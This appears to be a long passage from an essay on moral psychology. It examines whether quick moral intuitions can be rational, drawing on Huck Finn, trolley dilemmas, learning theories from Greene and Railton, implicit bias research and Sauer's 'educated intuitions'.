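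A principle against cruelty might be built into a ten-year-old in the same way. When he sees a man kill another for being clumsy, the cruelty makes him feel that the act is wrong, even though he doesn't consult any principle. If he later explains his verdict by mentioning the cruelty, he may be giving its actual cause, even if he only thought of that explanation afterwards. Miller finds this account of moral judgment more plausible than Haidt's.

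Huck's subjective rationality is hard to assess because it is unclear what counts as a reason from his own point of view. His reluctance to turn Jim in may be subjectively rational if principles built into his mind count, but it is not if only the principles he would state count. It could be objectively rational in either case.

One weakness of the theory, however, is that it is easy to invent a built-in principle to fit any verdict. For example, one could say that the hypnotised readers had a principle against people who do things "often". The variation test can show what a person's mind is sensitive to, but not whether that is a good reason for the verdict.

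Miller raises a further problem, based on experiments in which psychologists gave people a chance to help, either alone or with others present. Bibb Latané and his colleagues reviewed 48 studies. When the other bystanders were working for the experimenter, 75 per cent of people who were alone helped, compared with fewer than 53 per cent of people in groups. When everybody was a real participant, 50 per cent of people who were alone helped, compared with 22 per cent of people in groups.

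Even friends make each other less likely to help. In one experiment, pairs of friends helped about 70 per cent of the time, roughly as often as people who were alone. If each friend had independently had a 70 per cent chance of helping, the chance that neither would help would have been 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, so at least one should have helped 91 per cent of the time.

A person in trouble usually needs help just as much when several people are watching. If a built-in principle about helping people in need guided the bystanders, the presence of others should not make so much difference. Something else seems to influence them, such as a fear of embarrassment, which few people would give as their reason for not helping. Miller thinks this could support scepticism about whether we understand our own motivating reasons.

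This is a more serious problem than incidental disgust because the effect is much larger. By these figures, between about 30 and 56 per cent of the people who would have helped if they were alone failed to help in a group. But the studies measured what people did, and as Huck's case shows, people do not always do what they think they should. A bystander may judge that he ought to help but be too embarrassed to stand up. Or he may see that nobody else looks worried and decide that nothing is wrong, which would be a mistake about the facts. The victim's need also matters to bystanders, since they would be unlikely to rush to help someone who seemed well. The experiments show that people's responses to a moral reason can be weak and easily disturbed, but they do not show that people fail to respond to it at all.

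### The judgment Huck could defend

Some philosophers think that responding to a reason in this way is not enough. In *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency*, Karen Jones (2003) distinguishes creatures that track reasons from creatures that respond to reasons as reasons. A deer that runs from the smell of a wolf tracks a reason to run, but it has no idea what a reason is. People can also ask whether something is a good reason, and change what they do if it isn't. Tracking, in Jones's sense, requires more than a good record. But a feeling could pass the variation test even in a creature that couldn't think about reasons.

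Jones argues that emotions can alert us to important reasons that we cannot put into words, or even ones we sincerely deny, so acting against our own judgment is not always irrational. But she thinks an emotion lets us respond to reasons as reasons only if we would stop relying on it when we had good grounds to distrust it. We don't have to check it constantly, just as a woman can trust her watch all day without thinking about it, as long as she would check it if she arrived at the station and found that her train had gone.

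Huck believes he has good grounds to distrust his feeling for Jim, but he still can't overrule it. Jones could reply that if Huck reflected properly, he would distrust his beliefs about property instead. That is true, but he doesn't. He seems to track the reason to protect Jim without responding to it as a reason.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine think people must be able to shape and endorse their moral judgments by reflection for those to be real moral judgments. People use moral judgments to justify what they do, to make excuses and to hold each other responsible, so a judgment should be something they can defend. Many quick judgments qualify even if people don't reflect each time, because they can correct them later, as when somebody says, "I was too angry, I didn't mean it." A man who feels a flash of suspicion at a foreign accent, but thinks it unfair and tries to control it, would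 not want others to treat the suspicion as his real opinion.

By this standard, Huck's real moral judgment is that he ought to turn Jim in. He can give reasons for it, however bad, and he calls himself weak for not acting on it. Kennett and Fine agree that sympathy often tracks reasons, and that a conflict like Huck's should sometimes make people reconsider their principles. Clarke also gives a practical argument for reflection. After meeting the slave hunters, Huck gives up thinking about right and wrong, and Clarke believes this is why he later joins in Tom's cruelty without seeing anything wrong with it.

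Those who side with Arpaly can accept all this and still defend Huck's reluctance. Even if his real judgment is the one he can defend, that judgment is wrong, and only his reluctance responded to what the slave hunters would do to Jim. Calling one a judgment and the other a feeling doesn't settle which responds better to the reasons. Buss (2014), in *Experiments In Vivo, In Vitro, and In Cathedra*, argues that we cannot decide whether a fact is a reason without deciding whether a case can be made for treating it as one. There is a very good case for treating Jim's humanity as a reason to protect him, even though Huck can't make it.

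Endorsing a response does not make it rational, either. Ron endorses his principle about whom it is wrong to kill, but his endorsement would help only if it were itself a proper response to reasons. If that required a second endorsement, the second would require a third, and so on forever. If it doesn't, then a mental state can respond properly to reasons without anyone endorsing it, and Huck's reluctance could be such a state. Kennett and Fine can answer that they require only a capacity for reflection. But Huck has some capacity to reflect, and when he uses it on the raft, he reaches the wrong conclusion.

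The philosopher Zoë Johnson King objects that if Huck has no idea that he is doing the right thing, he does it by accident. Holton doubts her general principle because of the way cyclists steer. To turn left, a cyclist first turns the handlebars slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Most cyclists have no idea that they do this, but they don't do it by accident, since they have learned to do it reliably. Holton thinks Huck's case is different because he notices that he is protecting Jim, while cyclists don't notice how they steer. Still, the example shows that people can have a skill they know nothing about. Safaei likewise argues that responding to a reason takes competence, not a belief that one has the reason, just as a cook can make the best pie in the world while thinking it is one of the worst.

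Some evidence also comes from people admired for their moral conduct. Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, notes that they describe their responses to difficult situations as spontaneous, and argues that the best actions are both spontaneous and responsive to reasons. Although people are often wrong about why they acted, their reports that they didn't stop to think are more likely to be right.

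Huck is still not fully rational. Safaei thinks it is irrational to believe you ought to do something without intending to do it, even if you have good reasons not to. Huck's principles contradict his feelings, and he would be more rational if he changed his principles. But his reluctance to betray Jim can be a rational response even though he is wrongly ashamed of it. He had learned from living with Jim what the people who taught him his principles had failed to see, so his reluctance was not a lucky impulse.

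## The footbridge dilemma: intuitions learned from experience

If experience can train people's feelings, as living with Jim trained Huck's, an intuition might be rational because of how the person acquired it, even if they have forgotten the experiences or never noticed learning from them. Much of the debate about this concerns two imaginary emergencies called trolley problems.

In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers who have not seen it. You can pull a lever to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge dilemma, you are standing on a bridge over the track beside a very large man. If you push him off, his body will stop the trolley and save the five workers, but he will die. You are too light to stop it yourself. Most people think you should pull the lever but not push the man. Railton (2017) reports in *Moral Learning* that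 85 per cent of students in his introductory ethics class would pull the lever, while only 41 per cent would push the man.

People often explain the difference by saying that pushing uses the man as a means, whereas the worker's death on the sidetrack is a side effect. A third dilemma casts doubt on this explanation. In it, the sidetrack rejoins the main track just before the five workers, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits a large worker on the loop and stops. He is a means to saving them, just as the man on the bridge is, yet 90 per cent of Railton's students would divert the trolley. Without that explanation, most people cannot say why they would not push. As with Julie and Mark, they may be responding to a reason they cannot name, or to something that does not matter.

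### Two processes

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) attributes the pattern to two processes, one fast and emotional, the other slower and more controlled. The thought of shoving somebody to his death causes a strong negative feeling, and most people follow that feeling. Because the thought of pulling a lever causes no comparable feeling, people compare the number of deaths.

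This is called a dual-process theory, and Railton summarises the evidence for it. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains in 2001 and found that dilemmas like the footbridge produced relatively more activity in areas linked to emotion, while dilemmas like the switch produced relatively more in areas linked to working memory and controlled thought. Later experiments suggested that people specifically mind using their own muscles against the victim. Cognitive load interfered with judgments based on costs and benefits, and people made more of these judgments when a scene was harder to visualise.

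Not all the evidence fits the view that slow thought favours counting lives. On that view, thinking about their reasons should make people more sensitive to consequences, but it did so in only one of the three experiments that Kara-Yakoubian describes.

Greene used to suspect that the feeling that pushing is wrong was partly innate and specific to morality. He now thinks people mostly learn it, through the same general system that forms their other habits. This brings him close to Railton, though they still disagree about how far people should trust such feelings.

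### A lawyer's unease

In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale*, Railton argues that the affective system, which produces feelings, is a flexible learning system rather than a set of fixed responses. His main example is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. She has presented overwhelming evidence in her usual detached style, but she increasingly feels that she is losing the jury. At first she cannot explain why. She abandons that style, looks each juror in the eye, speaks with conviction and wins. The jurors had found her cold and condescending, and her years in court had taught her to notice such reactions before she could describe them.

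The lawyer's unease led her to break a habit, so it was not itself a habit. It also seems to pass the variation test, since she would presumably have felt at ease if the jurors had warmed to her.

Woodward and Allman, in *Moral intuition*, similarly regard moral intuition as a kind of social intuition, shaped by learning, that guides people through uncertain and rapidly changing encounters. People can form these intuitions without having experienced exactly the same situation. They think, for example, that someone who has never seen torture can still learn that it is a poor way to extract information by seeing how people react to deliberate pain and humiliation.

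Railton made up the lawyer, but Railton also cites experiments on rats. When a rat that has explored a maze comes to a fork, the part of its brain that maps the maze becomes active as if the rat were already moving down each path. While the rat rests, this activity sometimes traces short cuts that the rat has never taken. So even a rat can learn more than habits from experience. This doesn't show that people's moral feelings draw on anything so sophisticated, because people and rats also learn in a simpler way.

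### Stored values and mental models

In 2013 two psychologists, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett, independently applied a distinction from computer science to moral judgment. A model-based learner works out which actions lead to which outcomes and chooses an action by predicting its results. A model-free learner stores a single value for each action in a given situation, based on how well that action has turned out before. This takes much less memory and computation, but the learner keeps no record of why the action was good or bad.

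Railton gives an everyday example. He always flips the light switch at the top of the cellar stairs, because doing so has always let him see where he is going. When the bulb burns out and he goes down to replace it, he flips the switch anyway. He knows the light won't come on, but flipping the switch still has a high stored value.

A simple rule for updating a stored value is

V ← V + 0.2(r − V)

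Here V is the stored value of an action, r is the value of the latest outcome, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old V. Each outcome therefore moves V a fifth of the way towards r.

Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for pushing people. She pushes someone ten times, and each time that person gets hurt and an adult scolds her, an outcome worth −10. The first push changes the stored value to 0 + 0.2(−10 − 0), or −2. The second changes it to −2 + 0.2(−10 + 2), or −3.6. After ten pushes, it is about −8.9.

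Years later she imagines standing on the footbridge. Suppose the outcome of this push is worth +10, because it saves five lives at the cost of one, and standing still is worth 0. If she looks ahead, she will prefer to push. But her stored value for pushing is still −8.9, so pushing feels worse than standing still. Hearing about the five workers does not change the stored value, because the rule uses only outcomes she has experienced. She would have to push three people, with an outcome of +10 each time, before the stored value rose above zero (to −5.1, then −2.1, then 0.3).

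Cushman and his colleagues found that people sometimes dislike performing an action that looks harmful even when it can't hurt anyone. People disliked pulling the trigger of a heavy fake gun pointed at the experimenter's face and hammering on a trouser leg that they knew contained only a plastic pipe. Their aversion therefore seems to have been to the action itself.

In that experiment, the usual reason not to shoot someone was absent, but the feeling remained. On the footbridge, the man really would die, which is a strong reason not to push him. The stored value reflects that reason but not the lives of the five people on the track. Similarly, the feeling of the mother whose child screams at the doctor responded to his fear but not to his illness. If stored values explain the footbridge intuition, experience of real harm shaped it, but it is no guide to weighing one life against five.

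### Beckoning and waving

Railton doubts that a stored value for pushing explains the intuition, and made up further dilemmas to show why. In one, a large man on the far side of the track cannot see the trolley. If you beckon to him, he will step in front of it, and his body will stop it before it reaches the five workers. In another, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a sixth worker will see you wave and step into the trolley's path. In a third, a suicide bomber is rushing towards a crowded bus as you and a large man get off. If you push the man into the bomber, both will die on the pavement. If you don't, the bomb will kill five passengers.

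Railton asked his students whether they should do these things, and whether they would trust a friend or roommate more or less after learning that he or she had done them. Between 33 and 45 students answered each question. The table gives percentages and leaves out students whose trust would not change.

| | Should do it | Would trust the friend more | Would trust the friend less |
|---|---|---|---|
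| Pull the lever | 85 | 26 | 18 |
| Push the man off the footbridge | 41 | 0 | 78 |
| Wave to the five workers | 87 | 20 | 13 |
| Beckon to the large man | 42 | 0 | 79 |
| Push the man into the bomber | 70 | 41 | 20 |

Most students rejected beckoning, which takes no force, but most approved of pushing the man into the bomber, which takes a lot. They also judged waving and beckoning very differently, although the two gestures are almost the same.

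Railton suggests that people imagine the whole scene, including how the act would look to others and what sort of person could bring himself to do it. Somebody who can calmly lure a trusting man to his death seems callous. Although 41 per cent of the students had said that one should push the man off the footbridge, nobody would trust a friend more for doing it, so they were not simply distrusting anyone whose act they thought wrong. Their distrust also has some support from several studies, which have found that people who say they would push tend to score higher on measures of psychopathy.

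Railton admits that his polls are no substitute for controlled experiments. The students had seen the results of earlier polls, and the dilemmas differ in many ways. A defender of the stored-value explanation could also reply that people have a strong negative value for luring others into danger, which would cover beckoning but not waving. Model-free learning attaches values to actions in context, and there are many ways to describe an action and its context, which makes the explanation hard to refute. Reliabilism faces a very similar difficulty, known as the generality problem.

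Railton also points out that philosophers who have thought about the footbridge for years still feel that pushing is worse than pulling the lever. A habit like flipping the cellar switch would fade after a few weeks of darkness because Railton would be disappointed each time he flipped it. It is not surprising that the philosophers' feeling persists, since they have never pushed a man and watched five others walk away, and so have had no experience that could change their stored value.

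If Railton is right, the intuition responds to something real, namely what pushing would reveal about the person who did it. But that may be the wrong thing to respond to, because a callous person can do the right thing, and the question was whether you should push, not whether your friends would trust you afterwards. Railton acknowledges the difference. By the end of one term, 56 per cent of his students thought one should push, and he doesn't say they were mistaken. He asks only whether they would be wrong to sense that their reluctance was more than unthinking habit.

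Railton's polls about self-driving cars fit this explanation. At first only 38 per cent of students thought that a car should swerve into a wall and kill its rider to save five pedestrians. He then asked whose point of view they had taken, and most had imagined themselves inside the car. When he asked the first question again, 57 per cent said that the car should swerve, and a week later 63 per cent did. There was no driver whose character they could judge, so their intuition may have been less stable. But they may also have begun by focusing on their own safety, which is easier to correct once someone points it out.

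### Good data and a good trainer

Greene agrees that learned feelings can be intelligent, and he accepts Railton's view that people have good grounds for sensing danger in what Julie and Mark did. But he thinks learning produces good intuitions only under two conditions. The learner needs good data, meaning experience of cases representative of those she will judge later. She also needs a good trainer, meaning a person or other source of feedback that rewards what she values.

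Greene illustrates the first condition with fishing. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not on a frozen lake in Manitoba. For the second, he imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it cannot detect. The food tastes good every time, so the rat keeps learning to eat it until it dies.

He adds that a feeling can be flexible while a person is acquiring it but rigid when she uses it. Her horror at pushing the man may come from a lifetime of varied experience, but when she reads the dilemma, she can overrule the horror without being able to make it go away. Thinking longer does not necessarily help. If she doesn't know that the feeling is misleading, she may give it some weight and end up with a compromise between a good consideration and a bad one.

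Greene thinks the footbridge intuition is unreliable because people learned it in conditions very unlike those in the dilemma. In ordinary life, violence against an innocent person almost always makes things worse, but the dilemma stipulates that here it produces the best possible result.

Greene extends the point to other thought experiments that philosophers use against utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. One objection is that the theory would approve of slavery if slavery made the population happier overall. He asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half their life in order to own one for the other half. If nobody would, a world in which slavery increased happiness would be nothing like ours, and our feelings about real slavery are a poor guide to it.

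To illustrate bad training, Greene changes the story of the lawyer. In the new version, the lawyer's client belongs to a disadvantaged minority. The prosecutor is even more sensitive to the jurors' moods than she is, and uses this to stir up their racial prejudice without seeming to. The jury convicts an innocent man. Both lawyers have excellent intuitions about what will persuade a jury, because their careers have rewarded them for winning, but that training did not make them any better at seeing what justice required.

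Greene concludes that people's intuitions serve them fairly well in everyday matters such as lying, stealing and keeping promises, but badly in disputes between groups, where people have usually learned their intuitions from their own group. Railton also says that people who learn from an unrepresentative sample of society will acquire biased feelings. So the two agree on the general conditions for a good intuition, but Railton is more optimistic about how often people meet them.

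Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, known for studying skilled judgment, reached a similar agreement about intuition in general. In a joint paper that Greene quotes, they concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. The defence lawyer probably meets both conditions, since she can watch the jurors' faces and hear their verdict at the end of each trial.

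Moral intuitions only partly meet these conditions. Clara can learn from experience that fundraising letters about a donor's dead wife upset people, because some of them will write back to complain. But because of the calibration problem, she won't learn from any later event when it is right to upset them.

### Which experience is unrepresentative?

Greene's earlier work argued more directly from brain scans to ethical conclusions, and Berker (2009) objects to any such inference in *The normative insignificance of neuroscience*. He thinks that these arguments either rest on a bad inference or rely on moral intuitions that make the brain data unnecessary. If scans show that emotional areas are active when people refuse to push, it doesn't follow that their refusal is mistaken, because emotions can respond to reasons. One could add that people are responding to the use of muscular force, and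 that muscular force makes no moral difference. The second claim is a moral judgment that no scan supports. Anyone who accepts it needs only psychological evidence that people respond to muscular force to conclude that the refusal has a poor basis.

This leaves a role for psychological research, which can show what people respond to. In *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018) likewise argue that psychological evidence matters more than neural evidence for deciding whether moral judgments are reliable.

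Greene's argument about learning is better in this respect because it concerns the experience behind a feeling, not the feeling's location in the brain. But it too needs a moral assumption. He calls past experience of violence unrepresentative because that violence had bad consequences, while violence on the footbridge has good ones. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent person whatever the consequences will say that the footbridge resembles ordinary violence in the way that matters most, and that ordinary experience is therefore a good guide to it.

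Greene could answer that people would have the same feeling even if only consequences mattered, because the bad consequences of ordinary violence are enough to produce it. If so, the feeling is weak evidence that killing is wrong regardless of the results. But this does not show that pushing is right, so both sides need arguments that do not depend on the feeling.

Philosophers disagree widely about how much weight such feelings deserve. *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?* (Allman and Woodward, 2008) contrasts philosophers such as Peter Singer, who regard moral intuition as a store of misinformation and bias, with others such as Frances Kamm, who come close to requiring that a moral theory agree with it. Evidence that people learn their intuitions in a sophisticated way does not settle the matter in Kamm's favour, because the same kind of learning produces prejudice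 in people whose experience is skewed. A philosopher who uses an intuition as a premise should therefore give some reason to trust it in the case under discussion.

This demand applies to people trying to convince others. An externalist can still say that the lawyer was justified in acting on her unease. But anyone who has read Greene's argument has a defeater for the footbridge intuition, whether or not she wants to convince anyone.

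### Learning from how things turn out

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) tested whether people change their moral decisions after seeing the results. In four experiments, 2,328 participants worked through 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and a comparison of costs and benefits favoured the other. One dilemma was whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. After every choice, participants read what happened next. For a randomly selected group, following the rule always ended badly and going by costs and benefits always ended well. For everyone else, it was the other way round.

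In the first experiment, the share of people who went by costs and benefits rose from 52 to 68 per cent in the group for whom this worked and fell from 56 to 44 per cent in the other group. Many participants seem to have learned something more general than which action to take. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between two charities, one supporting conventional medical research and the other promoting trials that infect healthy volunteers with a virus to speed up work on vaccines. Those for whom going by costs and benefits had worked gave the second charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 in the other group. This difference was small, and in the third experiment the effect on donations was clear only among people whose earlier choices suggested that they had learned about whole strategies, such as following rules. In the fourth, the effect appeared in such people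 about two hours later, in a study they thought was unrelated.

These results show that people's moral decisions respond to evidence about consequences. They also illustrate Greene's first condition. The two groups sensibly learned opposite lessons from the outcomes they saw, but the researchers had arranged those outcomes, so neither group found out whether following rules works better in real life.

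The experiments give less evidence about intuitions than about choices. Participants' ratings of how morally right the actions were changed less consistently than their decisions did. Maier and colleagues also asked participants to imagine harmless imitations of violence, such as shooting a prop gun, and found no significant difference in how the two groups felt about these acts. The thirteen stories changed people's choices, but apparently not the kind of aversion that the footbridge dilemma arouses.

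A later experiment separated the two kinds of learning. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues had 130 people make the same decision 125 times. A wagon carrying explosives and dangerous germs was out of control, and the participant could send it towards a city's reservoir, where it might cause a disease that would kill about two people, or down a closed track, where it might kill a colleague. In 30 per cent of cases a computer error sent the wagon the other way, and participants knew when this had happened. The outcome could be good or bad whichever track the wagon took.

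Suppose a participant chooses the reservoir, but an error sends the wagon down the closed track and the colleague escapes. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose the reservoir again, because a good outcome followed that choice. A model-based learner becomes less likely to choose it, because the good outcome happened on the other track.

When there was no error, participants repeated their choice 90 per cent of the time after a good outcome and 87 per cent after a bad one. After an error, they repeated it 89 per cent of the time whatever the outcome, as one would expect if the two kinds of learning cancelled each other out. Tahmasebi and colleagues estimated that model-based learning had an average weight of 45 per cent in people's decisions and model-free learning 55 per cent. So neither Railton's rich mental models nor Cushman's stored values seem to be the whole explanation.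 But the outcomes had only a small effect, and participants may have learned only about these two tracks, not about morality in general.

Other recent work bears on Greene's second condition, the need for a good trainer. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* reports that people who received feedback on which choices were morally correct learned the researchers' arbitrary rules within 30 trials, and kept using them after the feedback stopped. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* simulates how people might learn whose welfare to consider. The simulated agents gave others more weight when considering them had turned out better than expected, and less when it had turned out worse. Some agents learned in markets that rewarded cooperation with strangers, and others in environments that rewarded exploitation. An agent that learns from its own rewards could follow this procedure perfectly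 and still come to ignore people it benefits from exploiting.

What people learn also depends on what they notice. According to UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), a summary of a talk by Falk Lieder, people learn how much distant others should count partly by attending to how their own past actions affected those others. A shopper who never finds out who sewed her shirt can't learn from how her purchase affected the workers who made it, however good she is at learning.

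But people do not learn only what those around them reward. Railton describes children who, from about the age of six, refuse to eat meat although their families eat it. They are more likely than children from vegetarian families to say they want to reduce animal suffering. Their parents presumably praised them for finishing their dinner, so approval at home does not explain their refusal. A girl who has thought about where sausages come from may later be repelled by their smell without thinking of pigs each time.

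## People who unlearn prejudice: intuitions shaped by earlier reasoning

That girl pushes her plate away without reasoning, but she did the reasoning earlier. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, argues that many quick judgments may also be shaped by earlier reasoning. She thinks Haidt overlooks that people can use private reasoning to stop an automatic reaction before it becomes a judgment and, with practice, to change the reaction itself. Her evidence comes mostly from research on stereotypes.

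### Reactions that people overrule

Haidt had used stereotyping as an example of intuitive judgment. He cited a 1989 experiment in which Patricia Devine showed people words too briefly for them to notice. For one group, 80 per cent of the words related to the negative stereotype of Black Americans, compared with 20 per cent for the other group. Everyone then read about a man whose behaviour could be read as hostile or not, such as refusing to pay his rent until his landlord repainted his flat. The first group rated him as significantly more hostile.

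Fine replies with experiments in which people had a motive to judge carefully. In 1994 Thompson and colleagues used a similar method to bring good or bad character traits to people's minds, then asked for their impression of somebody. People with no special motive to be accurate read the traits into that person, but those whom the researchers had motivated to be accurate did not. In a second experiment, some participants also had to keep a string of digits in mind, and only motivated participants with no digits to remember avoided the effect.

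In another experiment, Pendry and Macrae had people listen to an elderly woman called Hilda describing herself. Some expected to work with her on a task for a cash prize. Throughout, participants had to switch off a light whenever it came on. Those who expected to depend on Hilda described her in the least stereotyped terms and were also slower to switch off the light, which suggests they were paying her more attention.

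Automatic processes need little attention, so Fine concludes that these people were using conscious, effortful processes, the kind Haidt calls reasoning. They were making an effort, but they may not have been reasoning about the person they were judging. Pressly and Devine found that people who thought it unacceptable to stereotype African Americans rated an African American man less stereotypically than other people rated a man whose race they did not know. Someone who was only weighing the evidence would have no reason to overshoot like this. The participants may have adjusted their answers to be safe.

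Fine's evidence on anger is closer to moral judgment. Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock showed people a film of a teenager being brutally beaten, then asked them about defendants in unrelated negligence cases. The film made people judge the defendants more harshly and pay less attention to mitigating circumstances. But angry participants who expected to explain their judgments to a researcher overcame this bias. So people can sometimes keep an irrelevant feeling from influencing their judgments if they know they will have to defend those judgments.

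### Guilt as a warning

These experiments show people overruling a reaction on a single occasion. Fine relies mainly on work by the psychologist Margo Monteith to argue that people can also change the reaction itself. When Monteith and her colleagues asked people how they would react to members of stereotyped groups and how they should react, over 90 per cent gave different answers to the two questions. People low in prejudice felt guilty about this difference.

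Monteith thinks this guilt helps people change. A woman notices that she has reacted in a way she disapproves of, feels guilty, and thinks back over what in the situation set the reaction off. Those features become cues that, when she meets them again, make her hesitate long enough to respond differently. With enough practice, she may no longer need to hesitate.

To test part of this model, Monteith and her colleagues gave low-prejudice white participants the Implicit Association Test, in which people press one of two keys to sort names as Black or white and words as pleasant or unpleasant. White participants are usually slower when Black names share a key with pleasant words. The researchers told the participants their scores and discussed what these implied about racial bias. In a later task that seemed unrelated, participants said whether they liked various words and names. Those who had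 felt guilty about their scores paused at the Black names and were more likely to say they liked them. The pause suggests the names had become cues, although people who had just learned they were biased may also have wanted to make a better impression.

Monteith and Corrine Voils looked for people who no longer needed to pause to reject prejudice. They asked people low in prejudice to rate jokes, some of them racist, while doing a second task that was either slightly or very distracting. Those who had reported a gap between how they would react and how they should react liked the racist jokes more when the task was very distracting. Those who had reported no gap disliked the racist jokes equally during either task. Fine suggests that this second group had come to reject prejudice automatically.

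Moskowitz and colleagues found something similar in men who had long tried to judge women fairly. After seeing a woman's face, other men read out words that fitted the stereotype of women faster than words that did not. The men who tried to be fair showed no such difference, and a further experiment suggested that they were suppressing the stereotype without intending to.

Both studies compared different people and did not follow anyone over time. The people who disliked racist jokes even when distracted may have trained themselves to do so, or they may have grown up in families where nobody told such jokes. The best evidence of change in Fine's paper is one participant's recollection. As a child, this person picked up an anti-gay insult from a much-admired brother. After learning more about homosexuality, the participant "began to feel bad about myself" for using it. This is the kind of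 history Fine has in mind, but the participant does not say whether the old reaction went away.

### How well the evidence has held up

Since Fine wrote in 2006, psychologists have failed to reproduce several well-known effects from that period's research on priming, in which a word or picture influences a later response. They have also tested many ways of reducing implicit bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures changed people's scores on tests like Monteith's, but often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. They generally produced only trivial changes in behaviour, and Forscher and colleagues found no sign that the changes in scores caused the changes in behaviour.

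The changes don't seem to last either. *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions* (Alexander, 2017), a review of a book by Hanno Sauer, cites a large study in which various procedures reduced implicit bias immediately, but the effect was gone after a couple of days.

This is strong evidence that a short session does not cure anyone of prejudice. It is weaker evidence against Fine, because most of the studies used a single brief session, while she and Monteith describe people who correct themselves repeatedly over a long period. *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers* says that repeated practice is an important part of changing behaviour, yet only about 41 per cent of the training programmes it reviewed took place over more than one day. Reaction times also do not measure moral judgments. A man may be slow to sort Black names with pleasant words and still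 immediately find a racist joke nasty.

Still, it seems easier to keep a biased reaction out of a judgment than to get rid of the reaction. There is fairly good evidence that people can do the first, but much less that they can do the second. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* reviewed 38 studies in fields such as law and forensic science. Changing how people made decisions, for example by changing what information they could see, worked in 14 of 18 studies. Trying to change the people themselves worked in 7 of 18.

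### Educated intuitions

Sauer (2014) built a theory of moral judgment on the idea that reasoning shapes intuitions in his doctoral thesis, *Educated Intuitions*, which he later turned into the book Alexander reviewed. Dabbagh (2018), who also reviewed the book in *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions*, explains that Sauer compares moral intuitions to habits. Reasoning helps to form, maintain and correct people's habits of judgment, even though they don't usually reason their way to a verdict. It can do this before a verdict, by preparing people to react in a certain way, or afterwards, by leading them to react differently the next time. A judgment can therefore be quick and emotional and still be rational.

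Suppose Marta has always laughed when her uncle imitates people who stammer. A colleague tells her these jokes are cruel, because people can't help stammering and may stop speaking up if others laugh at them. Marta thinks of a quiet man in the accounts department and agrees. The next Sunday she laughs anyway, then feels ashamed. The Sunday after that, she recognises the voice her uncle puts on and stops herself from laughing. For some months she still laughs when she is tired. A year later she winces as soon as he begins. She no longer thinks of her colleague's argument, and if her uncle asked what was wrong with the joke, she might say only that it was nasty.

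By Haidt's definition, Marta now has a moral intuition. Her uncle might even think she is dumbfounded. But she has the intuition because she once accepted a good argument, and it matches that argument's conclusion. Beliefs can stay justified in a similar way. A man who once worked out that a fixed-rate mortgage would suit him best may remember the answer long after he has forgotten the sums. He is still justified in believing it if he did the sums correctly, but forgetting a mistaken calculation doesn't make the belief any better justified.

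But interest rates change, and then he should do the sums again. Marta may also have to reconsider her reaction. Suppose she goes to see a comedian who jokes about his own stammer. Her colleague's argument hardly applies, since the comedian chose the subject and is in no danger of being silenced. If Marta winces anyway, her habit has become like Railton's habit of flipping the cellar switch when the bulb has burned out. She may then realise that she minded people humiliating somebody, not the subject of stammering. If she can later laugh with the comedian and still wince at her uncle, her intuition passes the variation test.

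This is why, on Sauer's account, reasoning must maintain and correct intuitions as well as form them. A person who could never revise a habit might have had a good reason to acquire it, but the soundness of her later judgments would depend on the world staying the same.

Sauer's main evidence that real people can do this is an experiment by Paxton, Ungar and Greene, in which people became more accepting of Julie and Mark's night together after considering a good argument in its defence. Alexander objects that these people may have changed their minds without changing their intuitions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer, even to people who have measured them and know they are equal. Someone who accepts the argument about Julie and Mark might likewise still feel that they did wrong.

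Researchers could adapt the experiment with racist jokes to test whether people's intuition about Julie and Mark has changed or they have only set it aside. They could wait a few weeks and then ask people about the siblings during a distracting task. People who had only set their intuition aside should tend to condemn the siblings again, whereas people whose intuition had changed should not.

Alexander also doubts that we can learn much about one kind of intuition from evidence about another. Sauer relies partly on research into implicit bias, but an association between a name and an unpleasant word may work quite differently from a feeling that somebody has been cruel. The association might be easier or harder to change than Marta's amusement. Alexander concludes that Sauer has not yet made his case, and this seems right about the experiments. But Alexander's objections do not show anything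 wrong with the theory, and people like Marta may still exist.

### An argument against eating meat

Nobody knew what had formed the participants' reactions in the racist joke study, but Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) knew which argument their participants had been given. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, they divided students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels, discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a film about factory farms. Rachels argues that modern meat production makes animals suffer a great deal and that our enjoyment of the taste is not a good enough reason for it. The other group had a similar lesson on giving to charity.

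Singer and Cokelet expected the students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel did not, because he had found that although ethics professors are more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, they say they eat about as much of it.

In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43 per cent of those who had studied meat agreed that it is unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Students who had studied meat bought less of it afterwards, and the effect seemed to last for at least several weeks. Very few became vegetarians, and most of the change came from many students eating somewhat less meat.

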